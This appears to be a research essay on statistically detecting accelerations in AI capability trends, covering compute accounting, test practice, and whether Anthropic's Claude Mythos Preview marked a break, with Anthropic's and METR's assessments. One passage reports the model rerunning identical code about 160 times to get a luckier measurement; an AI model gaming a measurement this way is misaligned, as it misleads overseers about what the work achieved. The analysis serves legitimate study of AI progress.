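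Evaluation can be slow even for the models people most want to understand. Epoch AI had not yet published an official ECI score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when Todd asked whether it had broken the trend in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so Todd had to use other people's estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

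In one case, an alarm may already have come late. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, almost four months after that date, agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had far better information than the public has. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data.

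The size of a change can also remain uncertain a year after it begins. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, a year after the apparent break of October 2025, put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval alone would rule out an unchanged pace fairly comfortably, but the lowest alternative estimate is close to no change.

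### What would shorten the wait

More models would shorten the wait, but halving it through extra releases alone would take eight times as many. Evaluators could get some of these extra models by scoring every model released around the same date, including smaller ones, instead of only those that set records. Each group of similar models would need its own baseline, and eight models from one developer would provide much less evidence than eight independent ones.

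Measuring the same models in more ways would also shorten the wait. Cao and colleagues designed their method for machines with many sensors and found that the delay falls as the change affects more of them. Three independent capability measures, each as precise as the ECI in the example, would cut the wait from just under eight months to a little over five. The actual reduction would be smaller because existing measures overlap. A private set of tasks would therefore help more than another index built from the same benchmarks.

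Reducing noise shortens the wait for confirmation more than adding releases does. Repeated runs reduce only the noise from randomness in a model's answers, not the noise from which questions the test happens to include. If these two sources contributed equally, four runs per model would shorten the eight-month wait by about five weeks, and unlimited runs would shorten it by less than two months.

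Building harder benchmarks may now be more useful, because the strongest models have the widest error bars. Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Evaluators need to have harder tasks ready before the pace changes, or else test older models on them afterward.

Access to internal models would remove the delay before release, which no statistical improvement can do. It would also add data points at the end of the series, where they carry the most weight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the company's estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz thinks it also ruled out reading the public scores as a single jump with no change of pace. Others doubt that internal data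 were essential. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the ordinary ECI already shows Anthropic's break in late 2025, though from sparse and noisy data.

Both could be right, since public scores can show a break before they show its shape. What outsiders learn from evaluators' internal access also depends on how much the evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on much of the case and cannot rerun the analysis with a stricter test.

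## How can a new idea be told from hidden compute, better data or training for the test?

Outsiders can rule out some rival explanations for a break, but they can rarely prove that a new idea caused it. A confirmed break means only that b, the part of capability that counted compute doesn't explain, has risen faster than usual. Uncounted compute, better data, practice on test-like tasks or a larger research effort would have the same effect.

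These causes also tend to occur together. Epoch AI notes that around the 2024 break, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began releasing reasoning models, all within a few months. A test based only on dates cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### Reinforcement learning and its small base

The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per parameter per token of text, covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes attempts at a task, which takes two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, which takes another six. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses the estimate

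reinforcement learning compute = 8 × parameters × tokens in the attempts

The 8 becomes 10 if the developer also runs a reference copy of the model on every attempt.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, then trains it with reinforcement learning, during which it writes a trillion tokens of attempts. Pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reinforcement learning 8 × 10²³, or 9% more. On GPQA Diamond, where ten times the compute adds about 12 points, an observer who overlooked that 9% would set the prediction less than half a point too low. Even if reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, the error would be only 3.6 points. Miscounting these operations therefore can't explain a large jump by itself. A more important factor is that an operation used for reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one used for pretraining,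 at least at first.

Epoch AI's ninefold estimate for o1 was typical of early reasoning models. Across the GPT and Claude pairs the researchers examined, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The multiplier depends on the test; for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times higher on a mock mathematics competition than on GPQA Diamond.

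Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. OpenAI's o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the model used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains entirely to the later stages of training, saying that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base. Others are less sure which base o3 used, and no company has published a full breakdown.

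Such growth can cause a speed-up that fades even if researchers still have new ideas. In the invented example, where k is 5, suppose every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 6 points and pretraining compute stays constant. The table counts pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total compute | Actual gain | Gain predicted from total compute | Surplus |
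|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 6 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 6 | 8.5 | −2.5 |

The method worked equally well at every step, but the first step looks like a breakthrough and the last looks like a disappointment. Developers would also struggle to get enough compute for the last step. A developer who could only double total compute at that point would triple reinforcement learning compute and gain about 3 points.

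Ord expected this to happen soon. From OpenAI's charts, Ord calculated that raising a score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, and predicted perhaps another jump or two before further gains required far more compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original chart, there were few data points, and one study found that a newer method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one. So far the slowdown has not shown up in the ECI, whose top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. That rise doesn't refute Ord's arithmetic, because better methods or renewed growth in pretraining may have made up for the extra compute that reinforcement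 learning needs.

Outsiders can do little to check directly for hidden compute. Even a leaked count of chip-hours would have to be converted into operations, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, pretraining would perform twice as many operations as reinforcement learning in the same number of chip-hours.

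### More thinking per answer

Training compute figures leave out inference compute, which can raise scores a great deal. Ord finds that a reasoning model often goes from 20% to 80% on a benchmark when it uses 100 times as many tokens per answer. Developers also have more inference compute available. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

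Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much of the first reasoning gains came from longer thinking, although they used much the same data on Claude. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Ord attributes most of the gain to longer thinking. Their estimates differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking. At the slope Ord describes, 2.5 times as many tokens would add about 12 percentage points, which count as a gain from training under Epoch AI's method. Ord compares the models at equal token counts, which is the better test for a new training idea.

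Anyone who can pay for access to two models can run that test. The observer gives both models the same series of token budgets and plots each one's score against the budget. If the new model's advantage disappears at equal budgets, inference compute explains it. If its curve is higher throughout, something else must contribute. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the price per answer is a useful second measure.

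*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied the inference budget on seven difficult benchmarks. Raising the budget above typical published levels improved scores substantially on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the cybersecurity tests, but much less on a health benchmark and two software engineering ones. At large budgets, newer models did better mainly because they could solve more problems and did so more reliably, rather than because they consistently needed fewer tokens. That suggests real improvement between generations, but a single published score can greatly understate what a model could do with a larger budget.

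Longer thinking can't explain the gain in one comparison. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach that score in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold.

A stricter check is to remove written reasoning altogether. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering. The best could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's ordinary horizons doubled about every seven months over much of that period, so models have improved without longer thinking, but more slowly.

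### Compute borrowed from a larger model

A small model's compute figure also leaves out the compute used for any larger model that wrote its training text, whether for distillation or as synthetic data (practice material that the web lacks). This is one reason Epoch AI finds training compute hard to define.

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was trained partly on 2 trillion tokens generated by a trillion-parameter model. Generating them took 2 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹², or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which adds 44% to the small model's pretraining compute. If training the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP, adding that too would bring the total to almost 13 times the original figure. On GPQA Diamond, the first correction raises the predicted score by 2 points and the second by 13. There is no agreed way to divide the larger model's compute among all the products that benefit from it.

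Shared lineage can also make two models hard to compare. Epoch AI couldn't cleanly compare DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model R1, because DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1 that was based on an older model.

A simple check for distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is whether any existing model could have been the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a capability without advancing the frontier. Distillation is therefore a good explanation when a small model beats its prediction, but a poor one when a model sets a new record, unless that model was trained on the outputs of a stronger one that its developer has kept private. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if this had happened.

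### Is better data a new idea?

Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025, has nearly the same design and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to more data and to data chosen to match the abilities that people test. Two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge estimates that most of it came from large AI developers.

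Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from data. For nanochat, a cheap replica of GPT-2, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that better data accounts for 8× of the roughly 100× saving that cheaper hardware doesn't explain, or a little under half on a logarithmic scale. Nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit. Ho and colleagues tried to separate data efficiency from other gains and found that data efficiency accounted for most of the progress, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

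The ablation studies of transformers can't settle this either. An early version of one left only about a threefold gain unexplained, and a forum reader suggested that data could have contributed no more than that. One of the researchers replied that the team had not claimed this. The study measured loss on a fixed dataset, and better data may improve task performance much more than it improves that loss.

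Whether a gain from better data counts as a new idea depends on how the developer got the data. Hiring twice as many doctors to write medical questions is more like buying chips, and an observer who knew the spending could subtract its usual effect, as with compute. A cheap new way to generate reliable practice problems in any field would be a new idea. An observer can tell the two apart by checking whether progress spreads to fields where the developer bought no new data. Companies rarely disclose what they bought, so outsiders can only look for gains in areas where nobody would have paid for training material.

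The distinction may matter less than it seems to someone who wants a warning of faster progress. One reply to Millidge describes a company that repeatedly finds skills its models lack, builds training material for them and adds it to the next run. Such a company could automate many jobs without a deeper breakthrough. Millidge, however, thinks that having to cover every skill at such expense suggests general intelligence is further away.

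### Practice for the test

Training data that matches the abilities people test can also make a model look more capable than it is. The data may include the actual test questions or only questions of the same type. Training on similar questions is legitimate and much harder to detect.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of practice on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to mention adding question-and-answer material to pretraining, and fitted this equation:

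accuracy = α × max(0, log(compute) − c) + θ × N + chance score + noise

Here c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute, so it plays the same role as a jump in b. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

The researchers then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. Someone who saw only the original scores would have reported a jump in efficiency that a modest amount of training could remove. After the extra training, the amount by which models released since November 2023 had raised the best score at each level of compute was one-sixth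 as large.

Two further experiments support this interpretation. When the team trained some copies of the older models on the practice material, those copies gained a lead over the others about as large as the newer models' lead, and it vanished once all the copies had received the same training. The team also tested models on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks normally scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in that format but gained one when the team rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, so the advantage probably came from familiarity with the format rather than from memorised answers.

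The study predates reasoning models, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the approach to small ones. Wang and Heckel avoided practice sets because, on one benchmark, the choice of set changed a model's accuracy by more than 16 points. Instead, they used reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer. They then trained on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding whatever answer the model gave most often. Scores on questions held back from this training were almost as good, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation.

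Versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that developers had trained for reasoning at first scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models received Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost disappeared. The versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, which suggests that they had learned more than the style of the test.

I don't think this result shows that reasoning training adds nothing. Wang and Heckel's preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it gives the base model a small amount of the training they are testing. Their result fits the view that the base model already had much of the ability and needed little training to use it. It may not apply to frontier models, whose developers spend far more on reinforcement learning.

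*No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned different base models on the same data and found that a model with a lower initial score could overtake one that started higher if it learned faster. Comparing models after a single amount of fine-tuning could therefore favour the wrong one. It is safer to compare how much fine-tuning each model needs to reach a given score.

Giving models equal practice requires control over their training, so outsiders can generally do this only with open-weight models. Only someone with the training data can search it for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of search can find copied questions, but finding no matches doesn't rule out practice on the same kind of task.

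For closed models, the best substitute is a new or private test that both old and new models take. If a new model gains 12 points on a public benchmark but only 4 on an equally difficult private one, training for the test could explain the other 8. This comparison requires the older models' scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. That is a good reason not to equate index scores with competence at work, but without results for earlier models it can't show whether the latest gains reflect real improvement.

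### Experiments that separate the causes

The most direct test of a supposed innovation is an ablation, like those on small transformers. Millidge proposes one for data that would train a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each separately on 2022 data and 2025 data, using equal compute for each run. Suppose the new design alone saves 2× in compute, the new data alone saves 8×, and the two together save 24×. The separate savings multiply to 16×, so the remaining 1.5× comes from the combination and can't be credited to either alone.

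Researchers would have to repeat the four runs at several sizes, because some gains grow with scale. Three sizes would take twelve runs. Academics can afford this for small models, and Ho would like to see it done at larger scales. For a frontier model, only the developer has both the recipe and the compute, and the result may be too commercially valuable to publish.

Outsiders can instead wait to see whether the gain spreads. A jump that only one company achieves could come from its private data, a very large training run or test practice. If others with different data soon make the same jump, a transferable method becomes a more likely explanation. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, such a gain would first appear in one developer's own term and later in the progress shared by the whole field. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months behind the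 closed frontier in cybersecurity, so confirmation can take half a year. The spread of a gain can also mislead, because competitors may have distilled the first model or all expanded reinforcement learning at once.

### More research instead of one idea

Progress can also speed up because companies are doing more research, rather than because of any single idea. AI-company headcount has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release, according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and much of that compute can go to experiments.

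AI systems now add to this effort. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Neither figure measures research progress. Agent spending started from a small base, as reinforcement learning did, and may fund many experiments that produce nothing useful.

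In a common model, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Suppose r is 1 and research effort has long grown 2.4-fold a year, the same rate as headcount. With a k of 5, b then rises by 5 × ln(2.4), or 4.4 points a year. If AI agents raise the growth of effort to fivefold a year, b should eventually rise by 8 points a year. It rises by only 5.8 points in the first year and 7.4 in the second, because old research still makes up much of the total. Faster research therefore steepens the trend gradually, whereas a single large idea can produce a jump.

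METR notes that measuring how much progress research done by AI has caused requires estimates of what human researchers and training compute contributed, as Anthropic attempted in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. These effects are hard to separate because all three have been growing together. If staff numbers, experiment compute and agent use rise in the same year, a faster rise in scores doesn't show how much each contributed. A company could learn more by giving similar research teams different amounts of agent help or compute. Outsiders have only rough figures for spending and headcount, which don't show how much useful research the agents did.

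The table lists the pattern that each cause would leave if it acted alone.

| Cause | Pattern in the data | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| New training idea | Higher scores at equal training and inference compute, on new tests as well as old ones; other developers follow | Equal token budgets, new tests and spread; retraining only for open recipes |
| More reinforcement learning compute | Large gains where computers can check answers; the surplus shrinks as this stage takes more of the budget | Very little without company figures |
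| More inference compute | The lead disappears when models get equal budgets | Scores at several budgets |
| Distillation or synthetic data from a larger model | Small models beat their predictions but do not pass the best teacher | Whether a stronger model already existed, unless it was private |
| Better data | Gains concentrate in fields with new material; loss on a fixed text may barely change | Gains in fields that developers had little reason to target |
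| Practice for the test | Gains on familiar formats; the lead shrinks after equal practice | New tests for any model; equal practice for open-weight models |
| More research, including by AI | A gradual bend made up of many small improvements | Rough trends in staff, spending and agent use |

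## Was Claude Mythos Preview a break in the trend?

Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but the company's next few scores looked more like a single jump than a faster pace. Scores from later and unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more likely. Anthropic tested for a break when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, so we can compare the result at the time with what seven more months of data added.

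### Anthropic's test in April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AECI uses the same stitching equation as the public index but adds Anthropic's internal results to Epoch AI's scores. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of results, so the sets are weakly linked, and a model's AECI score isn't directly comparable with its public ECI score.

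To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic took the best-scoring setting of each Claude model and kept only the models that beat every earlier one. It then fitted two straight lines and calculated the ratio of their slopes, much as Ho and colleagues had done. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the turning point instead of searching for the best break date. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

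Anthropic also checked whether the ratio held up when it removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. In a walk-forward check, it refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This check addressed the possibility that a new model always looks exceptional at first, before designers have written tests that are hard enough for it. If Opus 4.6 had also looked like a break on the day it came out, the apparent break at Mythos Preview would mean little. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable but acknowledges that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method used.

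For its error bars, the company refitted AECI 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. This procedure can make the bars too narrow, because any two random draws of 80% share most of their benchmarks. In the simplest case, where a score is an average over independent and equally noisy benchmarks, the refits vary by only a fraction of the true standard error:

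√((1 − 0.8) / 0.8) = 0.5

If Anthropic didn't correct for this, an interval of ±4 points should be about ±8, at least for a reader who treats the benchmarks as a sample of all the tests the company could have used.

The largest problem was that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few determined its score. On every attempt, the model solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic uses from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

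### Why the slope ratio varied so much

With the turning point placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With it placed at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The higher ratio depends on very little data. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 61 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no other frontier model lies on the later line. At the old pace, scores would rise 2.6 points in 61 days. An error of 2.6 points in Mythos Preview's score could therefore double the slope, and its error bars were wider than that.

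The announcement date matters almost as much. If Anthropic had waited another month to announce the same model, the later slope would have been about a third lower and the ratio would have been 2.9 instead of 4.3. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, so dating models by internal use would have raised the ratio.

A model's distance from the old trend is a steadier measure, because it doesn't involve dividing by a short interval. Anthropic used it in the system card for Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted one line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate.

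The size of the error bars determines how surprising that lead is. Anthropic's later models have intervals of roughly ±4 points or more. With an interval of ±4, Mythos Preview's standardised residual is about 2.8, which would be unusual for a model on the old trend. If the true interval is ±8, the residual is only 1.4. Both figures ignore the uncertainty in the trend line, which was fitted to eight models. The jump was probably real, since Mythos Preview also did much better than Opus 4.6 on many separate tests, but the index alone is not enough to establish its size.

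### Was it more than extra compute?

A lead of 5.8 points corresponds to 3 to 8 times as much training compute, using the earlier conversion formula. This assumes that a point on AECI is equivalent to a point on the ECI, which is only roughly true.

| k | Compute-equivalent gain of 5.8 points |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.4× |
| 0.168 | 4.3× |
| 0.12 | 7.6× |

Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the jump in capability exceeded what compute would predict. Leaked material described the model as the start of a new tier, larger than Opus. One outside guess put its training compute at around 10²⁷ FLOP. If Opus 4.6 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also a guess, compute grew about tenfold between the two models.

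The old line already includes some growth in compute. At fivefold a year, compute grows by a factor of 1.3 in two months, so a tenfold rise would be about 7.6 times the usual growth. That would explain the whole jump, even with the lowest of the three values of k. If compute had only doubled, around 4 of the 5.8 points would remain unexplained.

Moving up to a larger tier would also produce a level shift without any new idea, unless the company kept moving up.

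### What the next models showed

Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old line, well within the usual error. Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to it, since the two were announced nine days apart, so the score is weak evidence for some readers' view that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it didn't count as a frontier model and had no effect on the slope ratio.

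The stronger models that followed barely raised the top score. Mythos Preview had scored about 161, judging by Anthropic's chart. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, Opus 5 scored 162.1, and Mythos 5.1, which came out around September, scored 162.0.

We can compare that last score with two forecasts that start from Mythos Preview's score of 161. If Mythos Preview was a level shift, scores should have kept rising at 13.6 points a year and reached about 167 in five months. If the pace had doubled, they should have reached about 172. The actual score was 5 points below the first forecast and 10 below the second. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 each have an interval of ±4, so the difference between them has an interval of about ±5.7. The scores were therefore just compatible with a level shift but not with a doubled pace from April onwards. By September the old trend line would have risen to about 161, so the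 lead that Mythos Preview had opened over it had almost disappeared.

There are several possible reasons. Mythos Preview may have scored high by chance in April, or Anthropic may have brought forward progress that would otherwise have arrived over the summer. The shortage of hard benchmarks may have compressed the later models' scores. Anthropic also updates the index over time, so Mythos Preview's score may have changed since April.

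Other tests also suggested a large step followed by small ones. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up a program that trains a language model. Results had depended on which processor each run used, so in June Anthropic repeated the test on a fixed set-up. Opus 4.6 sped the program up 31×, Mythos Preview 61× and Mythos 5 70×. Anthropic lists the earlier figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as 30× and 42×, so the flawed set-up had understated the gap between them by more than half.

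METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But the tasks weren't hard enough to show the model's limits, and METR relied partly on extra information from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview on its cybersecurity tests.

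In September, an observer would therefore have had good reason to call Mythos Preview a level shift, or even a temporary lead. Scores then rose sharply again. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 174. (Fable is the version of Mythos that Anthropic sells to the public, with extra safeguards.) At 14 points a year, a 10-point gain would take more than eight months, but the two models came out a few months apart.

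Two jumps in a year are hard to distinguish from a faster pace. If large jumps continue at that rate, the distinction won't matter, because the average slope will be higher either way. Mowshowitz's argument that the scores no longer fit a single jump relies on Anthropic's unreleased models, which fill in part of the gap between the public releases.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic runs this test because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In April, the policy's threshold for automated research was either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automating AI research. Anthropic summarised the second condition as compressing two years of progress into one.

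Only acceleration caused by AI counted, so Anthropic used the slope ratio mainly to rule out such acceleration. It reasoned that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up dramatically. This inference could fail if growth in compute slowed in the same year that AI made researchers faster, because the overall pace could then stay the same. A real change can also take a year or more to show up in such a short series.

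In April the test did find a bend, and Anthropic argued that AI was not the cause. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time, which were older and weaker. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers saw more of the evidence than the public did.

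Anthropic also pointed out that the slope leading up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear later, in its successors' scores. This is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to help from Mythos Preview, but it also means that no test of past scores could show that the model was below the threshold.

The argument about productivity was more contentious. In an informal staff poll with 130 responses, respondents estimated on average that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain of about 40×, roughly ten times the poll average.

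Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress by about 1.75×, not far from the threshold. A simple formula shows where the disagreement lies:

overall speed-up = 1 + s × (L^e − 1)

Here L is the uplift to researchers' work, e is how strongly research progress responds to that work, and s is the share of ordinary progress that comes from better methods instead of more compute. Cotra has since used assumptions equivalent to an e of 0.5 and an s between one half and two thirds. With those values, a fourfold uplift speeds up overall progress by 1.5× to 1.7×. A doubling would require a 40-fold uplift only if e were about 0.25 to 0.3, and a fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by about 1.3×. Anthropic didn't publish its value of e, so readers couldn't check the most important number in the argument.

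Finally, Anthropic reported that in the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only claims of success, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

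### Criticism of the evidence

Anthropic placed the model below the threshold mainly for a reason separate from those arguments. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking to staff and observing their work, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Among the failures the company described, Mythos Preview ended one optimisation task by running about 160 more experiments, many of which repeated identical code to try to get a better measurement by chance.

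The system card also includes a survey of 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, but it didn't do so.

A month later, METR (2026) criticised similar evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. METR thought the staff survey was weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

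METR's broader objection, that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers, also applies to the April assessment. Anthropic had considered this possibility for Mythos Preview and called it unlikely by default. It expected a dramatic acceleration to require either very broad abilities or narrow ones so powerful that staff would notice them. A few months later, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal, although Anthropic still judged its models well below its researchers.

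### From "not yet" to "about twice"

Anthropic's public assessments changed slowly. For Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that neither AECI nor its internal measures showed a sustained, dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and it reached much the same conclusion for Opus 5. For Mythos 5.1, it still rated the risk from automated research as low.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which also covered unreleased models, described early signs of acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that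 one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

METR's assessment followed on 5 November. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup near 1.3x or 3x. News coverage often omitted these caveats. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states, without either caveat, that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

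METR found a slope ratio of 1.9 on AECI, very close to the 1.86 that Anthropic obtained in April by placing the turning point at Opus 4.5, in late 2025. Placing it at Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of 4.3, which proved far too high for the following months. The longer stretch of data gave the better forecast in this case, although one match could be luck.

If the faster pace began around October 2025, as METR's break date implies, Mythos Preview did not start it. The model's score was unusually high for a trend that had already steepened, and the flat scores over the summer were unusually low for it.

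### One company or the whole field?

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

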